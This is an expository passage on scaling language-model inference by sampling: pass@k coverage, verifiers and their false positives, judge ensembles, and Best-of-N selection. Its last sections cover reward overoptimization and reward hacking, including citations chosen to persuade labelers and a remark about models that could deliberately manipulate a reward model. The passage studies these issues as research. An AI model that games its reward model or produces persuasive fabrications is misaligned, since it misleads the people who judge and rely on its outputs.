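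Two hypothetical models show the difference. Model A gives every good answer one-twentieth of its probability in the data. Its average log ratio is 3.0, but it can produce any good answer in about 100 samples. Model B matches the data exactly on 90% of good answers and gives the other 10% a probability about 22,000 times too low. Its average log ratio is only 1.0, so it has the lower loss, but a tenth of the good answers are too unlikely to appear in that many samples.

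Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on a graph problem. The average gap between the model and the data shrank throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than the average gap did when N was large. They propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament, and in this experiment the versions chosen this way had better pass@N than those chosen for the lowest average gap.

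They do prove a link between the two measures:

share of answers with a ratio of N or more ≤ average log ratio / (log N − 1)

The link is weak for long answers because the average log ratio adds up over tokens. With an error of 0.01 per token, it reaches 10 for a 1,000-token answer. For N = 1,000, the bound is then 1.7, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

Their main theorem, however, shows that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage faster than it achieves low cross-entropy, and without the dependence on answer length. For example, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 in the data but does not appear in the training sample. A model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it zero probability, which makes the average log ratio infinite, yet coverage misses only 0.1% of answers. The theorem assumes that the kind of model used can represent the data distribution.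 It matters for a given task only if the data also contain good answers to that task reasonably often.

### Sharpening

Sharpening means moving probability toward good answers that the model already gives. In an ideal form it doesn't reduce coverage at all. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, a penalty for moving away from it. For right-or-wrong problems, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor everywhere:

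new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

If post-training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by 100, a success rate of 0.3 becomes 0.98, a rate of 0.01 becomes 0.5, and a rate of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. The success rate rises on every problem, so coverage can't fall for any number of samples k.

The losses in the experiments must therefore come from how training works in practice, with few samples per problem and shared parameters. Simply adding the penalty doesn't prevent them. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems at risk are those that the original model solves only through repeated sampling. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its original distribution on those problems and sharpen it only where right answers are already common.

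### Loss of variety

Sharpening also makes a model's answers more alike. To test whether this explained the lost coverage, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's, which suggests that random variation in wording doesn't fully replace trying different approaches.

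None of these experiments measures how much variety post-training removes from open-ended answers such as advice or stories. A pass@k score doesn't measure this either, because two very different essays may both be good. To see how a loss of variety could affect Best-of-N, suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that post-training raises the mean to 1 but halves the standard deviation. With a perfect scorer, the best of 16 answers has an expected quality of 1.77 before post-training and 1.88 after. With 100 answers, the original model overtakes the post-trained one, 2.51 to 2.25, for much the same reason as in mathematics.

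### Training for many samples

Developers who know that users will draw k samples can train for that directly, by rewarding the model when at least one of k answers is right. The objective for each problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its derivative with respect to p shows how much a small improvement on that problem counts:

weight = k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than 0.000001 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on hard problems. *RSPO* (2025) explains that further improvement is redundant at a success rate of 50%, because ten attempts would all fail less than once in 1,000 times. The weight doesn't help when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because there is no success to reinforce.

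Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. Raising the chance of a correct answer on a single problem raises both measures, but they can conflict when a change helps on hard problems and hurts on easy ones. Pass@k training allows such a change because it gives easy problems almost no weight, whereas ordinary training gives them enough weight to prevent it.

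Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on MATH problems in five separate runs and tested it on 500 others. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The two objectives began to conflict within the first 125 steps. They compare the results only with the starting model. Ordinary training might have raised pass@1, so the loss from training for pass@8 instead could be larger than 2.4 points.

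Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, found a better trade-off with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on known answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, weighting each problem by how much it mattered to success in 64 attempts.

| Samples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning for 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 38.7% |
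| 16 | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| 64 | 59.8% | 67.6% |

The model in this experiment was trained on final answers without any reasoning, so the extra eight points of coverage at 64 samples may come from more varied guesses rather than better mathematics. Another model, trained for majority voting on written solutions, reached 26.2% accuracy with 64 votes, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain is smaller than the gain in coverage, but users can get it without an answer key.

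To train a model for Best-of-N, Ousherovitch and Tewari weight each answer by the rank of its reward. The weight is N × s^(N−1), where s is the share of the model's answers with a lower reward. For N = 16, an answer with a higher reward than 95% of the others has a weight of 7.4, while the median answer has a weight of 0.0005. Nearly all the learning therefore comes from the few answers with the highest rewards. If the rewards come from a reward model, these answers are also the most likely to be overrated.

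## Choosing an answer without an exact checker

Without an answer key, someone who has sampled 10,000 answers to a mathematics problem needs another way to pick one. Brown and colleagues tested three methods on their GSM8K and MATH samples from the two Llama 3 models: majority voting, Best-of-N, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. The reward model was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked highly for reasoning on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

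Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000. Over the same range, the most improved of the three selection methods went from solving 40.50% of problems to 41.41%, which is about one more problem out of 128, for a total of 53.

Brown and colleagues place the plateau at "several hundred" samples in their abstract, at about 100 in the text and before 100 in a figure caption. By any of these figures, nearly all of the 10,000 samples brought no further improvement. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same data and found that a single sample from this model is right 27% of the time on average, so selection adds about 14 percentage points before it plateaus.

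### Why a vote can't find a rare answer

A correct answer can win a vote with far fewer than half of the samples. If 30% of samples give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over a few hundred samples will almost always pick the right one. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer, as Wu and colleagues' theorem implies.

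In an extreme example from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 200 solutions to one AIME 2024 problem and then scored each for correctness.

| Final answer | Solutions out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |
| Nine other answers | 19 | 0.22 or less |

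Majority voting picks 1 by a huge margin. If the proportions stayed the same in 10,000 samples, about 6,200 would end in 1 and 50 in 601. Picking the solution with the highest verifier score returns 601, because a verifier can score each solution regardless of how many others agree with it. For this to work, though, the verifier had to score the right solution above all 199 wrong ones.

### The ceiling on resampling

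The simplest way to use a verifier that accepts or rejects answers is to keep sampling until it accepts one. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Then each attempt has a chance

a = p × t

of producing a correct answer that the verifier accepts, and a chance

w = (1 − p) × f

of producing a false positive, which is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Attempt number k supplies the correct final answer if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 attempts and attempt k is both correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − a − w)^(k−1) × a. Adding these up for N attempts gives

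P(correct answer returned) = a/(a + w) × [1 − (1 − a − w)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/(a + w) is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. It doesn't depend on N, so more attempts can't raise the result above it. Iyengar shows that the same formula holds when someone draws all N answers first and picks at random among the accepted ones.

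Suppose each of a model's attempts has a p = 1% chance of being correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts about 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are correct.

| Maximum attempts | Coverage | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
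| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 34% | 66% | practically 0 |

With up to ten attempts, the verifier is nearly as good as an exact checker. By 1,000 attempts, almost every problem has at least one correct attempt, but two-thirds of the returned answers are wrong.

With the same verifier and a model with p = 50%, 98% of accepted answers would be correct. To reach 90% with p = 1%, the verifier could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, which would fall from 34% to 20% if the verifier missed half of them.

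### Programs that pass the wrong tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on the Python exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier. The researchers then ran the much larger hidden test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which of the passing programs were correct. They used at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise, from models ranging in strength from Cohere's Command Light to GPT-4o.

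A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also rounds each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contain only integers. On another exercise, Code Llama 7B wrote a program that passed even though it dropped duplicates when sorting a list of number words.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. The relationship was close to linear and held across model families. This leads to a simple condition under which a weak model can never catch up by resampling:

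P(strong model correct on one attempt) > P(weak model correct, given that its program passes)

For example, suppose a strong model is right on 87% of first attempts, and only 80% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct. The weak model will still be right only 80% of the time, even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that likewise couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, however many samples they drew.

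The ceiling depends on both the model and the tests, so better tests would raise it. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. These made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises in the analysis and 128 of the 321 from MBPP. A few false positives are debatable, such as a program that reports an error when given an empty list, where the hidden tests expect an empty list back. However, programmers rarely have even tests like the original ones for a new program, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how tests written by a language model would change the results.

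### When another attempt does harm

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a bug that gets through the tests may do far more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues therefore awarded 1 point for a correct program, deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for an incorrect program that passed the tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. They treated computation as free and looked for the limit on attempts that would earn the most points.

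The best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With a large enough penalty, it was zero.

This happens even though each attempt is independent of the last, because some exercises are easy and others are hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of exercises are easy and are solved in 87% of attempts, while the other 42% are hard and are solved in only 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, so a passing program is correct 96% of the time on an easy exercise but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

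One failed attempt lowers the probability that the exercise is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. Later attempts are therefore almost all on exercises where a solution that passes usually has a bug. With these numbers and a penalty of 1 point, the best limit is two attempts. With a penalty of 2 points, the best limit is one attempt, and above about 5 points it is better not to use the model.

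For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the best number of attempts was much higher than these low limits when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Filtering can also reduce accuracy when there are too few attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, with another language model scoring its patches. The agent's first patch fixed 32.5% of the issues. Discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter removed some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. A developer who wants to avoid bad patches might accept that loss.

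### Combining weak verifiers

One response to this ceiling is to combine several weak verifiers into a better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 openly available reward models and language-model judges. A judge here is an ordinary language model prompted to assess whether an answer is correct.

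Simply averaging the scores works badly, since some verifiers are much better than others. Weaver estimates how reliable each one is, almost without answer keys:

1. It converts every score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers.
2. It counts how often each pair of verifiers votes the same way.
3. It finds the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers that best explain these counts.
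4. It uses those rates to compute the probability that each answer is correct, and returns the answer with the highest probability.

The third step relies on accurate verifiers agreeing more often. If half of the answers are right, two verifiers that are each correct 80% of the time agree on 68% of answers, while two that are correct 60% of the time agree on 52%. In the last step, if a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its accepting vote multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the vote multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Weaver still needs labels for about 1% of the test questions, mainly to estimate how many answers are correct overall.

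Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The average in the table covers MATH-500 (500 questions from MATH), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and two versions of MMLU (a test of academic knowledge).

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
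| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closes almost four-fifths of the gap between voting and coverage, and scores slightly higher than a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini (86.7%). Brown and colleagues' plateau was therefore partly due to the selection methods they tried.

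This gain requires a lot of computation. Running all the verifiers on 100 answers takes about 35 exaFLOPs per question, or 35 billion billion arithmetic operations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. They trained it on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the other 20%, so it may not work as well on a new kind of question.

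Weaver has trouble when correct answers are rare, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues found on a set of hard olympiad-style problems. Iyengar's reanalysis of their released data suggests that its success also depends on the task. Picking the answer with the highest combined Weaver score gave 86–93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, less than the 46–49% from asking one randomly chosen judge about each answer. Iyengar used answers from an older Llama model and a larger set of GPQA questions, so the 43% doesn't directly contradict the 72.1% in the table.

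### Models that check their own answers

Zhao and colleagues used one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write, check and compare solutions. It wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each solution up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs and searched it for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks in which the model judged the answer correct. If the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the solution that won the most pairings became the final answer.

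| Test | Questions | One sample | Majority of 200 | Self-verification | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Self-verification beat voting on all four tests, but it closed only between a fifth and just over half of the gap to coverage. Part of the remaining gap may come from lucky guesses. Some of the reasoning puzzles ask for just three yes-or-no answers, so 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right combination. Each result comes from a single run, and on AIME self-verification answered four more questions correctly than voting did.

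Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the number of samples grew, even on questions where a correct answer was already present and the number of checks per solution stayed fixed. This is surprising because more samples bring more wrong solutions that could score highly. They attribute the result to differences in quality among correct solutions. A larger pool is more likely to include one with a clean argument, which the model can identify as correct more easily than one with gaps in its reasoning.

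Comparing solutions helped because places where two solutions disagree are likely to contain an error. On MATH, self-verification solved 457 questions without the final comparisons and 467 with them, while the vote solved 460.

At Gemini's public prices, the full procedure costs about $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks reduces this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduces it to $12. With Flash as the checker, the number of correct AIME answers fell from eight to seven.

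The method doesn't work with every model. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, self-verification scored within 0.6 percentage points of a single sample on all four tests. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that leading models are poor judges unless the prompt tells them how to check. They collected questions that had caused trouble in their own experiments and asked other models whether solutions to them were right. GPT-4o recognized 31% of the wrong solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 22.5%, close to the 20% that a judge would catch by rejecting one solution in five at random.

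Training a model to reason at length seems to make it a better judge. In this test, OpenAI's o1-preview recognized 80% of the solutions that reached the right answer by coincidence, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. It accepted every correct solution and caught 69% of the wrong ones. But if a verifier with those error rates screened answers from a model with p = 1%, only about 3% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Both models are from 2024 and the questions are unusually hard, so we can't infer from these results how often newer models make such mistakes.

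A graded score can do better than this calculation suggests. Accepting every solution with a score above 0.5 would have let through 26 solutions to the AIME problem above, 25 of them wrong, but returning only the highest-scoring one gave the right answer. Iyengar proves that, with many samples, the accuracy of such a method depends on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are correct. A verifier with a low overall error rate may still be unreliable on those answers.

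### Stronger generators and more judges

A verifier's error rate on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and calculated the share of each model's wrong programs that passed. Across 17 models, this share increased with ability almost without exception, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models produce fewer false positives, because the two papers measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so the tests miss many of them, but it makes so few mistakes that wrong programs can still be a smaller share of those that pass. For example, if GPT-4o were right 90% of the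 time and Vicuna 10% of the time, then with Iyengar's rates about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

For reward models, the problem can be fixed by adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer, but unit tests have no such threshold. Iyengar compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce.

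Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example with p = 1%, a second verifier with the same error rate and independent mistakes would cut false positives from 2% to 0.04% and raise the ceiling from 34% to 96%. Real judges' mistakes are far from independent. In Weaver's data for MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, about 15% would have. Weaver's method of estimating reliability assumes independent errors, so it is only an approximation.

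Whether a majority of several judge calls beats one call depends on a ratio. The ceiling a/(a + w) rises when the acceptance rate for wrong answers falls relative to the rate for right ones. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge with a majority of nine:

| | MATH-500, one call | MATH-500, nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |

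In relative terms, the acceptance rate rose by 5% for wrong answers and by less than 3% for right ones, which slightly lowers the ceiling. Accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, using nine calls reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and increased the number of right ones by 7%. Accuracy there rose by 1.2 percentage points with four samples and 4.8 with 64.

Those comparisons don't count the judges' extra calls against the budget. When each call counted as much as generating another answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best plan on GPQA, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, always using one call came within 0.1 points of the best plan. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, tests a model and its verifier on a small set of questions with known answers, then chooses the number of samples and calls. It came within about 0.1 points of the best plan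 in both tests, but it needs such a set, and the questions in it have to resemble the ones that follow.

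## Best-of-N judged by human preference and true reward

Mathematics and coding benchmarks come with answer keys or tests, so researchers can measure coverage on them. Requests for advice, explanations or summaries have no answer key, so whether a reply is helpful, honest and harmless is a matter of judgement. The same kind of judgement is needed both to select an answer and to define success.

This makes coverage hard to measure. Someone would have to decide how good an answer must be to count, and then judge every sample. Each additional sample would also be another chance for a bad answer to be misjudged as good, as with faulty unit tests.

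A simpler approach is to measure only how often the selected answer beats an unselected one. The judges should be people, or at least a different scorer from the reward model that made the selection. The highest of 64 scores is at least as high as any one of them, so if the same reward model judged, Best-of-N would seem to work even with a useless one.

### Early tests with human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from paid labelers and trained reward models to predict which summary people would prefer. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and had people judge the ones the reward models picked. They also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller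 N and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

The reward models had flaws that a large enough search could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it three-quarters of the time. The smaller one usually gave summaries a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts that told embarrassing stories and didn't ask for advice. When the researchers optimized strongly against an earlier reward model with reinforcement learning, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

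Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested Best-of-N in *WebGPT* on paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and cite sources, trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons, and used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter version. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time.

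The 68% figure isolates the effect of selection, because the same model wrote both answers. In the paper's better-known results, people preferred the selected answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures reflect the whole system, including the browser and the training, rather than selection alone.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that Best-of-N beats another random answer from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because that answer has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being better than all N candidates. For N = 64, the limit is 98.5%.

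Some of the gap between 68% and 98.5% may come from judges' mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If a judge picks the worse answer a quarter of the time, even a perfect scorer would win only about 74% of comparisons. The real limit is probably higher, since people should make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better.

### Preferred answers and true answers

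Human preference is a weaker guide to honesty than to helpfulness. Nakano and colleagues told their labelers to consider factual accuracy, and the models' citations made checking easier, but labelers still had difficulty spotting subtle fabrications. The researchers also warn that training on these preferences encourages a model to cite sources that labelers will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Best-of-N can select answers with the same faults if its reward model is trained on such judgements.

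On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the system's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had neither a browser nor selection, so the comparison doesn't show how much selection contributed. The answer selected as the best of 64 could still be false. For example, when asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish leads to success, the system replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

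### Measuring how far selection moves the answers

To study what happens as N grows, researchers need a scale for how strongly selection changes a model's answers. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. Selection makes some answers more likely by a certain factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers selected. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The standard figure for Best-of-N is

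KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from how Best-of-N changes each answer's probability. If a sampled answer scores higher than a share u of the base policy's answers, Best-of-N selects it when the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Since the answer could be any of the N samples, Best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). With N = 4, a top answer becomes four times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. The average of log u over selected answers is −1/N, which gives the formula.

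The figure is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Going from 64 to 1,000 samples takes about 16 times as much computation but adds less than 3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives each of two possible answers half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

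The formula is accurate when the N samples are almost certain to all be different. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. Long chat answers will often meet this condition, but one-word answers won't.

### A reward model in place of people

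Having people judge selected answers at many values of N is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model scored both answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher score as preferred.
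2. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. The proxies selected answers by Best-of-N, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

In this experiment the gold score is the true reward by definition, so the researchers could measure it for as many answers as they liked. As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score was still rising. This is reward overoptimization. A simple formula describes the gold score, measured from the base policy's average:

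true gain = d × (α − β × d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it made accurate predictions up to N = 60,000.

The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or N of about 147. These constants are invented to illustrate the shape of the curve.

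| N | KL figure (nats) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain is very flat around its peak. Sixteen samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and the gain doesn't fall to zero until N reaches about 24 million. With a reward model this good, taking too many samples mostly wastes computation.

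With a worse reward model, where β is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the gain peaks at about six samples and its maximum is half as large. By N = 147, the selected answer is on average no better than a single sample.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although the constants followed no clear formula as data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped considerably, but training four times on the same data didn't help.

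The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

### Why true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer that scores above average then has an expected quality above average too, but by a smaller amount:

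expected quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Selecting for a higher score would always raise true quality, but more slowly than it raises the score.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection favors answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

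The gold model is itself a reward model, and all the proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, so the results might not transfer to human judges. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, such as a labeler choosing an answer that only appears to be what she wanted. The researchers also thought the formula might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their models could not do.

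### How much more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) to find out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from a public collection of chat conversations and covered code, mathematics and many other topics. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested Best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each.

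The highest true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two formulas for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the square-root formula fitted significantly better than log M.

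Either way, growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2sM)})

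where K is the KL divergence allowed and s is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws is only about σ × √(2 log 2M) above average. Changing the policy beyond K ≈ log(sM) therefore can't be expected to add much, and it risks overoptimization. Nobody knows s for a real dataset, however, so the result indicates how the limit should grow with more data but not where to set it.

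The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. But they increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

### Recent tests with independent judges

Recent experiments often use a second reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues did. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why the judge needs to be separate. Small Gemma models answered 1,000 prompts, three reward models each selected from up to 405 answers per prompt, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the selected answers.

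All three reward models gave their own selections higher scores as N grew. The standard type of reward model gave the highest scores, even after the researchers put the scores on a common scale, but the independent judge rated its selections the lowest.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways to choose which pairs of answers people should label, using prompts from Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of 1,000 new prompts, reward models trained on the resulting labels each picked one of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two larger reward models judged the choices.

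The paper's own labelling method led to better choices than the alternatives. However, the paper reports its results as improvements over those alternatives, so they don't directly show how much Best-of-N improves on a single sample. Each judge also gives one overall score, so it's unclear whether an answer became safer or just more helpful.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares 113 reward models' scores on a new benchmark with how well they each picked one of 16 answers on seven tests. The correlation was 0.87. The part of the benchmark that tests factuality had the strongest correlation, so reward models that are better at recognizing false statements also tend to be better at selecting answers.

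This helps developers rule out poor reward models, but it is less useful for choosing among good ones. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Only one of the seven tests, AlpacaEval 2, is open-ended chat, and a language model judges the answers. Scores on the original RewardBench were also a poor guide in one case described earlier, where its top-ranked reward model barely improved on a single sample in mathematics.

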